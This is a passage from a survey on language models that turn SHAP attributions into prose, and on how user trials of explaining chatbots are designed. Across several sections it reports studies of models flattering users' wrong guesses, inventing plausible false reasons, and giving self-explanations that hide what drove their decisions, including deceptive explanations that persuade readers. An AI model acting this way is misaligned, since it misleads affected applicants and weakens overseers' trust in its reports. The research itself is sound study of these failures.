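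Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, call the causes and context that a narrative adds "assumptions" and evaluate them separately from faithfulness. In their example, a football team's many fouls lowered its predicted chance of winning an award, and a narrative might add that people don't appreciate aggressive play. Readers can use the SHAP table to check that fouls lowered the prediction, but not to check the reason given.

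The same researchers show how a language model can say something true about the world that misdescribes the predictive model. They reversed the direction of every contribution and the order of importance in SHAP tables for football, credit and student grades, then had four language models from 2024 write narratives from the altered tables. Depending on the language model, the narratives gave 15 to 31 per cent of the contributions their original direction instead of the one in the table. With unaltered tables, the language models got at most about 4 per cent of directions wrong.

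In the student data, these reversals were most common for past failures, which are hard to present as an advantage. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suggest that the language models made implausible inputs sound plausible. If so, a narrative is least reliable when the predictive model has learned something strange and the user most needs to know about it. Van den Bulck and colleagues still found plausible but false statements in narratives from newer language models.

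A statement can also be true of the model but doubtful as a claim about the world. Zytek and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a higher price for a house because it was built in 1930, and a language model that adds that older houses have better materials and a unique history. They present giving such reasons as a goal for future work. But older houses might instead be worth more because they are in expensive neighbourhoods, and the attribution to the building's age would look the same.

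### What people thought of the stories

People generally like explanations in prose. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of fake-review detection, participants preferred a language model's explanations to highlighted words on all six measures. On average, their preference was strongest on satisfaction and understandability.

*Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed study of people's reactions to narratives. Its system, XAIstories, uses GPT-4 to turn SHAP values or a counterfactual into a short story. In one survey, 66 members of the public found stories based on SHAP convincing in 93.2 per cent of cases. They answered yes or no, with no other explanation for comparison, and didn't see the SHAP values, so they couldn't check the stories against them. Thirty-six data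 scientists, who did see the values, found the stories convincing in 77.8 per cent of cases.

A convincing story can hide errors and gaps in the explanation. In the sample loan story, GPT-4 wrote that the applicant lived in their own house, although the data listed them as renting. It correctly reported that a record of repaying credit on time had counted against the applicant, but its only explanation was that the AI saw "some risk" in this factor. Five data scientists objected that the stories made assumptions that might not be correct, and one described them as "postulating beyond the facts".

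The counterfactual stories concerned six photographs that an image classifier had labelled wrongly. A program searched each photograph for a part that changed the label when blurred. For example, the classifier stopped labelling a lighthouse a "missile" when the program blurred a cloud. GPT-4 explained that the cloud might resemble the trail of a missile launch, but this was a guess, because the blurring showed only that the cloud affected the label.

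Eighty-two people wrote their own explanations and then read GPT-4's. When GPT-4 had been given the computed counterfactual, they found its explanation at least as convincing as their own in 75.4 per cent of cases. The figure was already high, at 66.8 per cent, when GPT-4 wrote without the counterfactual, so supplying it added only 8.6 percentage points.

Martens and colleagues also tested comprehension. Sixty-eight people answered four questions about credit decisions using stories and the same four using SHAP charts.

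| Question | Correct with story | Correct with chart |
|---|---|---|
| Which summary best explains the assessment? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| How would changing two inputs affect the decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Which statement matches the explanation? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Would you grant the credit? (agreement with the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant. The largest gain was on choosing a summary, but the prompt for the stories told GPT-4 to end with a summary, so readers could simply match the two. The question about changing inputs is a better test of understanding, but an attribution doesn't generally contain the answer, and some readers may have relied on common sense. Each of the eight questions also concerned a different applicant, so some of the differences may reflect easier cases. Still, the results suggest that lay people can extract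 the main point from a story more easily than from a SHAP chart.

### What language-model judges reward

Surveys are slow, so other researchers have had language models grade the narratives. Explingo uses GPT-4o both to write the narratives and to grade them. GPT-4o grades each narrative on how accurately it reports the SHAP values, how complete it is, and how closely its style matches a few examples. A formula scores its length.

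To check the accuracy grades, Zytek and colleagues labelled 50 narratives themselves, and the grader matched 96 per cent of their labels. But they had adjusted the grader's instructions on the same 50 narratives until agreement reached at least 95 per cent, so agreement may be lower on new narratives.

Giving the narrator examples to imitate can improve its style but make it less accurate, though careful selection of examples recovers much of the lost accuracy. The narrator scored 4.0 out of 4 for accuracy but 2.5 for style when it had no examples. One handwritten example raised style to 3.6 and lowered accuracy to 3.3. The best overall combination added three generated examples that had already passed the grader, and scored 3.8 for accuracy and 3.7 for style.

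The grader had trouble with context. Narratives about one set of PDF files scored zero for accuracy, probably because they used phrases such as "the larger file size" and the grader had no data on normal sizes. It also rejected a narrative that said a mushroom's lack of odour made it more likely to be poisonous, although the narrative correctly reported the SHAP values. Zytek and colleagues speculate that safety training made the grader cautious. They did not test whether the narratives helped people.

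In *From XAI to Stories*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) examined how the forecasting model, attribution method, language model and prompt style affect the grades that explanations receive. They generated 660 explanations of forecasts of one French household's weekly electricity use. Two language models graded each explanation from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance to lay people, relevance to experts and helpfulness.

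The choice of language model affected scores most. The averages were 4.66 for DeepSeek-R1, 4.29 for GPT-4o and 3.90 for the much smaller Llama 3, although DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the two judges. Prompting had a smaller effect. Merging seven drafts into one scored 4.44, while a single plain request scored 4.35 and used about a seventh as much text.

Including attributions made almost no difference to the scores. Explanations based on SHAP or LIME averaged 4.28, and those written without attributions averaged 4.24. Only relevance to experts improved, and only slightly. Accuracy scores were also close, at 4.53 with SHAP and 4.49 without attributions, because the judges had instructions to check only the information provided and not to penalise gaps. An explanation could therefore score well without any evidence of what had moved the forecast.

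In the study's sample explanation, the SHAP values showed that the week of the year lowered the forecast and a public holiday raised it. The language model added that autumn weather may reduce heating and cooling needs, and that people often spend more time at home on holidays. The forecasting model had no data on the weather or on who was at home.

High grades also don't show that a narrative is useful. A follow-up, *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), found that highly graded narratives didn't make language-model judges more accurate on any of five tasks. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich and Dhooghe, 2026) found no meaningful improvement in people's decisions compared with seeing the prediction alone.

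## When is the chatbot's explanation wrong, and do users notice?

A chatbot that answers our applicant has to interpret the question, pick a calculation, run it and put the result into words. It may also add statements that no calculation produced. It can make errors at any of these points.

| Error | Example from the loan |
|---|---|
| Misread question | While discussing debt, the applicant asks, "What if it was 30?" The chatbot sets income to 30 and reports a refusal. With a debt share of 30, the score is 6 and the bank approves. |
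| Wrong tool | The applicant asks what income would be enough. The chatbot uses the curve for the average applicant and answers 34. This applicant needs 44. |
| Misreported result | SHAP gives −5 for income and −8 for debt share. The chatbot swaps the two. |
| Invented reason | The chatbot says the bank was worried about unstable income. The formula has no input for stability. |
| Agreement with a wrong guess | The applicant says, "It was mainly my income, wasn't it?" The chatbot agrees, though debt took off more points. |
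| Unsupported certainty | The chatbot promises approval at 44,000. If the applicant takes on more debt to get there, the bank may still refuse. |

The best-measured errors are misreading the question and choosing the wrong tool. The tool-calling chatbots described earlier chose the right calculation for roughly 70 to 95 per cent of test questions, depending on the language model and the test. The other errors can occur even when the calculation is correct.

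### Misreported results and invented reasons

Van den Bulck and colleagues measured how often language models misreport SHAP results given in the prompt. They took 400 unfavourable decisions, 100 each from data on credit, promotion, remedial classes and law school admission. Five language models explained every decision, using its three largest SHAP values. Another language model then extracted each claim so that it could be compared with the original figures. The researchers checked 100 of these extractions by hand and found no mistakes in 94.

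These are the results for the credit data, as percentages of claims that were correct:

| Language model | Applicant's facts | Direction of influence | Order of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 92.7 | 93.0 |
| Mistral Large | 90.0 | 81.0 | 72.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.1 | 60.5 | 74.0 |
| Ministral 14B | 91.7 | 67.8 | 70.3 |

The language models mostly copied the applicant's facts correctly, but the cheaper ones often got wrong whether an input raised or lowered the prediction. Each explanation covers three inputs, so if errors were independent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would get all three directions right about 94 per cent of the time and GPT-4o mini about 22 per cent.

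Across all four datasets, 86 per cent of the wrong directions presented something that had helped the person as a reason for the decision against them. In the German credit data, for example, having no checking account counts in an applicant's favour, as does a credit history labelled "critical". Both sound like drawbacks, and GPT-4o mini never described either correctly. Van den Bulck and colleagues call this kind of error a "plausible falsehood".

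A language model may also invent a reason when there is none in the data. Suppose the bank raises its pass mark from 0 to 15, and someone applies with an income of 52, a debt share of 30 and a clean record. The score is 26 − 24 + 10 = 12, so the bank refuses. But compared with the average applicant, income added 1 point, a clean record added 3 and debt made no difference, so no input counted against this person. The true reason is that the bank now refuses even applicants who are somewhat better than average.

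The student data contained many such cases, because the researchers assigned remedial classes to anyone with at least a 10 per cent predicted risk of failing. For a third of the students, all three of the largest SHAP values pointed towards passing. In these cases, two of the language models described strengths as risks, telling students who had never failed a class that "you've faced challenges in the past".

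GPT-4o mini also sometimes changed the facts. It told employees who had received outside job offers that they had received few, and suggested this might show a lack of confidence in their current role.

These mistakes affect some people more than others. In the promotion data, having one to five years of experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini got the direction of this effect wrong in 37 of 39 cases. Women were about twice as likely as men to have experience in that range. Partly as a result, the explanation had the right direction for the most important input for 37 per cent of women and 70 per cent of men. The language model made the same mistake for both sexes, and hiding the employee's sex from it would not have helped.

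### Which kinds of explanation go wrong most?

SHAP values seem harder for a language model to put into words than other kinds of explanation. Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, took 20 questions that people had asked a chatbot about a loan or diabetes prediction. Each question had an answer from a fixed template, and an OpenAI model wrote a second one from the same information. Nine AI experts and 11 laypeople rated the factual correctness of both answers from 1 to 5, with the underlying explanation available for comparison.

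| Explanation type | Experts: template | Experts: language model | Laypeople: template | Laypeople: language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |
| Counterfactual | 4.49 | 3.68 | 3.17 | 3.77 |
| Similar past cases | 4.60 | 4.20 | 3.17 | 3.80 |
| Background knowledge | 4.52 | 4.60 | 4.09 | 4.29 |
| All | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |

The experts found few problems when the language model only had to rephrase a written passage of background knowledge. They rated it lower on explanation types that involve numbers, and lowest on SHAP. The SHAP ratings were low partly because the researchers described the values as a bar chart whose axis they had flipped so that positive bars always meant a good outcome. The language model sometimes misread the chart by giving the colours their usual meaning. A plain table of signed numbers might have produced fewer mistakes.

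The study had only five questions of each type, and a technical fault kept some participants from seeing the SHAP charts. Raters' agreement on factual correctness was close to chance, though the experts agreed somewhat more about SHAP. The gap for SHAP is large enough to take seriously, but the smaller differences between question types are uncertain.

### Agreeing with the applicant's guess

Unlike a printed chart, a chatbot can agree with a user who is wrong. Language models have a well-documented tendency to do this, known as sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a test of seven families of language models in which the user stated a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the answer is X". The models agreed 64 per cent of the time on average, with rates ranging from 47 to 95 per cent. In another test it cites, models switched from a correct answer to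 a wrong one in about 15 per cent of cases after the user disagreed.

The problem persists in newer tests. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) added a wrong suggestion to each exercise in a set and found that every model configuration did worse. In one version, the suggestion was a wrong answer that another language model had given earlier, along with its justification. This resembles asking one chatbot about a refusal and taking its answer to another.

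Having a language model reason step by step before answering can reduce sycophancy, but can also disguise it. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that when reasoning made a model more sycophantic on factual tasks, the reasoning often contained invented facts or calculation errors that supported the user's view. If our applicant blamed income, such a model might miscalculate the effect of debt as −4, which would make income's effect of −5 look worse.

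A chatbot can also mislead users with accurate figures. If a user asks whether income mattered most to a prediction, the chatbot could reply, "Yes, your income of 40,000 is well below the average of 50,000." Both figures are right, but the "yes" is wrong because debt mattered more.

Putting a computed result in the prompt may make a chatbot less likely to simply agree with the user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that when a seemingly reliable source contradicted the user, language models gave answers that matched the source more often than the user. A SHAP table from the bank's software could be such a source. But these studies tested general questions, not explanations of a predictive model, so it is unclear how often a loan chatbot would change its explanation to agree with the user.

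### When a language model explains its own decision

If a language model makes the loan decision itself, there is no table of figures to check its explanation against. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* instead uses the prediction test mentioned earlier, which is based on the idea that an explanation that accurately describes how the model decides should help an observer predict what it will do in similar cases.

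Suppose a language model refuses our applicant, with the explanation that the debt share is too high. An observer sees the application and the refusal, then predicts the model's decisions on 20 similar applications. One is identical to our applicant's except that the debt share is 30. The observer expects another refusal without the explanation but an approval with it, and the model does approve. The observer predicts 14 of the 20 decisions correctly without the explanation and 16 with it.

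gain = 80% − 70% = 10 percentage points

normalised gain = 10 ÷ (100 − 70) = 33%

The normalised gain is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved. Here the observer made 6 mistakes without the explanation and 4 with it, so the normalised gain is one third. A useless explanation scores 0, and one that misleads the observer scores below 0. If the observer had made only 13 correct predictions with the explanation, the gain would be −5 points and the normalised gain −17 per cent.

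The researchers ran this test on 18 language models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They used 7,000 pairs of similar cases, mostly real records about health, employment, income and bank marketing, plus a set of moral dilemmas. The two records in a pair differed in at most two facts. The observers were five language models, four of which were also among the 18, so the results don't show whether people would benefit in the same way.

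Every model's explanations improved the observers' accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, or 11 to 37 per cent after normalising. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5 to 82.1 per cent. The smallest models did worst, but size made no clear difference among the stronger ones.

The explanations might have helped only because they were sensible, and not because they contained information about the model's own decisions. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent. The drop was smaller for the other four families, at 1.7 to 3 percentage points. Explanations from other families therefore provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. The remaining tenth is evidence that a model's explanations contain some information about how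 it makes decisions.

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 mainly cited the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. The researchers then asked about a similar employee who had been there longer and had more education, and the two models gave different answers. All five observers predicted GPT-5.2's new answer correctly when they were given its own explanation, but incorrectly when they were given Claude's.

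Some explanations were badly misleading. For between 6 and 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. The rate was 6 to 9 per cent for the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models tested. (The observers might have got some of these cases wrong anyway.)

In one dilemma, for example, a self-driving car will kill four men if it continues straight ahead and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so its decision depended on gender, which its explanation had not mentioned.

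The normalised gain also varied widely by topic. It was 43 per cent for predictions about diabetes but only 6 per cent for the moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations did more harm than good.

### What older tests showed, and what the newer one can show

Earlier results were less encouraging. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues put a hidden cue in the prompt to push the model towards a particular answer, then checked whether the explanation mentioned it. In a loan version of the test, the prompt might contain ten earlier applications, all refused. Suppose the language model refuses our applicant and cites the debt share, but approves the same application when the ten examples include both approvals and refusals. This would show that the examples affected the decision and the explanation left them out.

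A result like this is strong evidence against one particular explanation, but it doesn't show how informative explanations are when nobody has planted a cue. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* adds that such cues change newer models' answers less often, and when a cue doesn't change the answer, the test can't show whether the explanation would disclose the cue's effect.

*From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper from July 2026, argues that most existing tests of faithfulness don't suit language models. Many of these tests delete or hide part of the input to see whether the answer changes. If an explanation cites the debt share, for example, hiding it should affect the decision. But the language model may still refuse the loan, either because it fills the gap with its general knowledge of borrowers or because it treats the blank as a warning sign. The unchanged decision wouldn't show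 whether the debt share had mattered on the complete form. Small changes in wording and random variation between runs also cause problems.

These objections are convincing for tests that create unnatural inputs, but less so for the prediction test, which mostly uses real records with every fact filled in. The researchers also got similar results with three versions of the prompt on one model. They estimated the effect of random variation by running two models repeatedly. For one of them, a perfect observer could have achieved a normalised gain of 78 per cent despite the randomness, but the actual figure was 36 per cent, so most of the shortfall had other causes. The position paper sets this kind of test aside in a footnote without examining it in detail.

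The prediction test covers only choices between two answers, mostly from short records, and the gain shrinks as the new case becomes less like the original. It also measures an average, so a bank could use it to compare two language models, but our applicant couldn't use it to tell whether their own explanation was misleading.

### Can people tell when an explanation is wrong?

In the study by Feustel and colleagues, laypeople could see the underlying explanation and were told to mark anything that went beyond it as incorrect. They still rated the language model's answers about as correct as the templates, while the experts rated them clearly lower. Laypeople also tended to prefer the language model's answers about SHAP, which the experts trusted least. Ordinary users would usually have no underlying explanation to check the answer against.

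In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can judge an answer from the explanation alone. In their main experiment, 122 people read exam or trivia questions, each with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all since replaced by newer models.

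People were overconfident in the language models' answers to the exam questions. The researchers had chosen many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only about half the time. People used to better performance might reasonably have expected more, and the size of the overestimate may be different in other settings.

Participants were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, they had more confidence in the correct one about 59 to 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The probabilities that the language models assigned to their own answers, which users don't normally see, were higher for the correct answer 75 to 78 per cent of the time. The explanations therefore failed to convey useful information in the models about how reliable their answers were.

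In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A chatbot that adds a paragraph about why banks dislike debt may therefore seem more reliable without being any more reliable.

Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence. In cases where the wording matched the language model's internal probability, people's estimates were closer to the truth and they were better at spotting wrong answers. But their own answers to the exam questions did not improve. Most lacked the knowledge to find a better answer, even when they had reason to doubt the one they had read.

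Asking a language model how sure it is may not work as well. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the models also rated their confidence in each prediction. Their high-confidence predictions were correct 57 per cent of the time and their low-confidence ones 68 per cent, although they rarely chose "low". High-confidence predictions came with more informative explanations. A high confidence rating on a loan refusal may therefore indicate a better account of the model's decision, but it is not evidence that the applicant would have failed to repay.

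People do even worse when an explanation argues for something false. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 1,192 people rate news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw feedback from an AI system, half of which was wrong, and could change their ratings. Some saw only a verdict of true or false, while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

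A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true headlines by 1.72 points. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively. The deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than the honest ones did, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

People who did well on a test of careful thinking were not significantly better protected against deceptive explanations. Those who said they knew more about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading one. People were somewhat less likely to believe a false headline when the reason given didn't support the verdict.

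The researchers selected these explanations for quality, and GPT-3 wrote them to defend a fixed verdict. A loan chatbot normally has no such aim, so the study doesn't show how often it would mislead people. It does suggest that they would miss false reasons that fit the decision. An applicant may be suspicious if a chatbot says the bank refused them because their debt was too low. But "Your income is unstable" is a plausible reason for a refusal, and the applicant can't see that the formula doesn't use income stability.

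The plausible falsehoods that Van den Bulck and colleagues found are of this kind. They present a fact that helped the applicant as a reason for the refusal. They are the most common errors of direction, and probably among the hardest to notice because they make the refusal sound reasonable.

### What running the model can and cannot prevent

A chatbot that runs the bank's formula doesn't have to guess the score. Xuan and colleagues designed theirs this way to reduce the risk of made-up explanations. Other software, such as the checker in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, can also compare the chatbot's reply with the formula's result. But that checker uses a language model to extract the claims from the reply, so it can make mistakes too.

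Running the formula won't reveal that the chatbot has misread the question. With an income of 30 and a debt share of 40, the formula correctly returns −7, so a reply that reports −7 would pass the check. Only the applicant knows that "it" meant the debt share, so the reply needs to include the values the chatbot used.

A checker that tests only rank, direction and value also misses invented reasons. *From Plausible to Actionable* recommends restrictive prompts, a fixed format for replies and a separate verification step. For the loan, the format could have one field for results from the formula and another for general remarks about lending. A claim about unstable income would then appear under general remarks, where the applicant would have less reason to think the bank had based its decision on it.

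The calculation itself may be misleading. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a chatbot can accurately report a tool's incomplete output. For example, the counterfactual of 44,000 overstates the income our applicant needs if their repayments stay the same. The applicant will aim too high even if the chatbot chooses the right tool, copies the figure correctly and adds nothing of its own.

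## How should an experiment with non-experts test a chatbot that explains?

People often miss errors in a chatbot's explanation, so their belief that it helped is weak evidence that it did. It is better to give them tasks with right and wrong answers and compare their results with those of people who had a different kind of help.

Such experiments seem to be rare. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched titles and abstracts and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 of them contained phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". The researchers read those and found that 128, or 0.7 per cent of the total, had tested a method with people. The true share is probably higher, because the search phrases did not include "user study", a common name for this kind of experiment. In an earlier survey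 they cite, one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences included an evaluation with users.

Many of the 128 tests were also weak. In some, researchers only asked people whether they found the method explainable. In others, they compared it with an obviously worse explanation. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part.

### Comparison groups

If people who use a chatbot understand the loan model better than people who see only its prediction, the improvement may come from the conversation, the SHAP values that the chatbot displayed, or both. A printed chart could have shown those values just as well. Comparing six groups of participants can separate the two effects.

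| Group | What people get | What a comparison with the row above isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | "Approve" or "refuse" | |
| Static explanation | The prediction and one SHAP chart | Having an explanation |
| Dashboard | SHAP, counterfactuals, curves and a "what if" tool | More kinds of explanation, and a choice among them |
| Written questions and answers | The dashboard and a fixed page of answers | Help in words |
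| Scripted chat | The dashboard and the same answers, chosen with buttons | Getting answers one at a time |
| Language-model chat | The dashboard and a chatbot that takes any question | Free questions and tailored answers |

A written page is the most useful comparison for the chatbot, because it is cheap to produce and contains much of the same information. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in a trial about bike rentals, reported in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*. They based their page on questions people had asked in a pretest and on the topics the chatbot was designed to cover.

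A fixed page still can't cover the specific applicant on the screen. For a closer match, researchers could give each reader a transcript of someone in the chat group discussing the same application with the chatbot. The reader would see the same words but would not have chosen the questions.

A computer should assign each participant a tool at random. If participants chose their own, those comfortable with AI might pick the chatbot and do better because of that comfort. Each person should use only one tool, since what they learn about the model with one will help them with the next.

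### Rules to fix in advance

Researchers preregister a trial by publishing their hypotheses, main outcomes, sample size and rules for excluding people before they collect any data. Otherwise, they can measure many outcomes and report only those that favour the chatbot. With ten independent outcomes and the usual 5 per cent threshold, a useless chatbot has a 40 per cent chance of appearing to make a difference on at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Preregistration also shows readers which results are exploratory. In their loan trial, for example, He and colleagues added the language-model chatbot after preregistering the design.

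Most participants come from websites that pay people to take part in studies, and some will hurry through. A bonus for correct answers gives them a reason to think. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of people making decisions with AI and found that 52 mentioned a bonus of some kind. Only five discussed how they had explained the payment to participants. It is unclear how much bonuses matter. The review cites one study in which rewards affected overreliance and another in which the amount at stake made no difference to trust.

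Participants who are asked what the model will predict should earn a bonus for matching the model, and those who are asked whether the applicant repaid should earn it for matching what happened. Otherwise, someone who has spotted an error in the model won't know which answer to give.

Groups also need equal time to learn. In the trial by He and colleagues, people without explanations took 22 minutes on average, and those with the language-model chatbot took 62. If the chatbot group had understood more, the extra 40 minutes might have been the reason. A fixed learning period removes this problem but hides a real drawback of chatbots, the extra time they take, so researchers should separately record how long people take when they are free to choose.

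The chatbot should be off during the test of understanding. Otherwise, our applicant could answer "What would the score be with a debt share of 30?" by typing the question into the chatbot and copying the reply, and a correct answer wouldn't show that the applicant had learned anything. Kruschel and colleagues removed the assistant at this stage, as did Xuan and colleagues in their trial of the Explanation Navigator chatbot. A test of decisions should leave the chatbot on, because a loan officer would normally have it at hand.

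### Measuring understanding

The most direct test of understanding is to ask people what the model will predict for new cases. Some of the predictions should go against common sense, since people could guess the rest without having learned anything about the model. In the loan formula, someone with an income of 30, a debt share of 10 and a missed payment scores 15 − 8 + 0 = 7 and gets the loan. Many people would probably expect a refusal because of the missed payment.

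People should also be able to find where the model goes wrong, and to test this, researchers need to know where its errors are. Kruschel and colleagues deliberately trained a poor model on too little data and compared it with one trained on all the data. Participants then had to identify the ranges of a variable, such as wind speed, where the poor model had the largest errors.

An experiment should also test whether people recognise what an explanation cannot show. Xuan and colleagues added the option "cannot tell from this explanation" to every question, and it was the right answer to six of the ten. For example, one question asked people which change would reach a target score when they had seen only a feature attribution. Someone who chose this option every time would score 60 per cent, so researchers should report a separate score for the questions that the explanation can answer.

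Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. If someone's average confidence is 80 per cent and they get 60 per cent of answers right, they are overconfident by 20 points. An explanation can widen this gap. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. With its explanations, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy only rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent.

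A five-point scale can show that confidence rose more than accuracy, but not by how much people overestimate themselves. For that, they need to state a percentage, and a payment rule called the Brier score rewards them for stating it honestly. Suppose each answer pays

10p − 10p × (stated probability − result)²

where the result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who is really 70 per cent sure earns 7.9p on average by saying 70 per cent and 7p by saying 100 per cent. Few participants will work this out for themselves, so the instructions should say that honesty pays best and check that people have understood.

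### Measuring decisions and reliance

For decisions, the basic outcome is accuracy, judged here by whether the borrower repaid. Agreement with the model is a different measure, because the model may be wrong. Accuracy alone doesn't show how people used the model's advice. Someone may be right because they judged the advice well, or because they would have given the same answer without it.

To tell these apart, researchers ask for a decision before the model's prediction appears and another one afterwards. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this two-step method in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used it to define two scores. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures how often people accept good advice that contradicts them:

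RAIR = cases in which the person began wrong and switched to a correct model ÷ all cases in which the person began wrong and the model was right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) measures how often they resist bad advice:

RSR = cases in which the person began right and resisted a wrong model ÷ all cases in which the person began right and the model was wrong

Suppose a loan officer judges ten applications and disagrees with the model about four. The model is right about two of the four. The officer switches to the model's answer in both of those cases, and in one of the two where the model is wrong.

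| Cases | Officer's first decision | Model | Officer's final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | right | right | right |
| 1 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 2 | wrong | right | right |
| 1 | right | wrong | right |
| 1 | right | wrong | wrong |

RAIR is 2 ÷ 2 = 1.0 and RSR is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. The officer accepted all the good advice but resisted only half of the bad advice.

The officer and the model were each right about seven applications on their own, and the officer's final decisions were right about eight. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only when the person with advice does better than either the person or the model alone, as happened here. If the officer had always followed the model's advice, RAIR would have been 1.0, RSR would have been 0 and the final decisions would have been no better than the model's. A single measure can be misleading. For example, the officer ended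 up agreeing with the model in nine cases out of ten, which could look like blind trust.

The six cases of initial agreement don't count towards either score. In one of them, both the officer and the model were wrong. That counts as overreliance under an older definition, but the officer would have made the same mistake without advice.

Schemmer and colleagues tested the scores on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the model's verdict, and the others also saw the words that had influenced it. Highlighting the words raised RAIR from 29.6 to 38.9 per cent, which was borderline statistically significant. RSR went from 71.9 to 69.5 per cent, which could easily be chance. People took more good advice, with no clear loss of resistance to bad advice.

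The scores have weaknesses. The officer's RSR is based on two cases, so it could only have been 0, 0.5 or 1, and someone who never disagreed with a wrong prediction would have no RSR. A chatbot may also change people's first decisions by teaching them about loans, so the groups being compared would have different disagreements to resolve. A trial should therefore also report overall accuracy.

### Why the model must make errors

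If the model were always right, participants would do best by always following it, so a chatbot that encouraged blind trust would score highest. RSR would also be impossible to calculate.

When a model is usually right, explanations that merely persuade people to follow it can seem to improve their judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations improved an overall measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations showed no sign of affecting people differently when the advice was right than when it was wrong. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them. The overall gain is therefore not evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

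The errors also need a pattern that people could notice. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors from random ones. An explanation might help a loan officer see that the model treats a student's debt like a pensioner's, but no explanation of the model could help with a default caused by an unforeseeable accident.

Deciding how many errors to include is harder. Schemmer and colleagues' model was normally 86 per cent accurate, but they chose reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. This gives more data on how people handle bad advice, but makes the model look much worse than it is. Kruschel and colleagues used an equal mix of good and poor predictions in the learning phase. They acknowledge that this may have affected how much people relied on the model, and they plan a more realistic error rate for their full study. A realistic rate requires more cases or more people to measure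 RSR equally well.

### Why ratings of trust and satisfaction are not enough

Ratings are quick to collect and can show whether people would want to use a chatbot, but not whether it has taught them anything. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts explaining seven predictive models, with and without a text written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the text raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and of their trust by 0.26. Nearly all of the gain in trust was statistically linked to the gain in perceived understanding.

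The study was preregistered and its result is clear, but it didn't test what people understood. Truss and colleagues point out that the text may have helped people read the charts, or may have sounded logical enough to give them an illusion of understanding. The ratings don't show which happened, and the researchers recommend tests of comprehension, error detection and reliance for high-stakes uses.

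Ratings don't predict behaviour very well either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of how much they trusted and relied on an AI system explained only 18 per cent of the variation in how often they followed its advice. How often people follow advice also doesn't show whether the advice was good. Raees and Papangelis note that someone may trust a system highly just because it tends to agree with them.

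### How many people a trial needs

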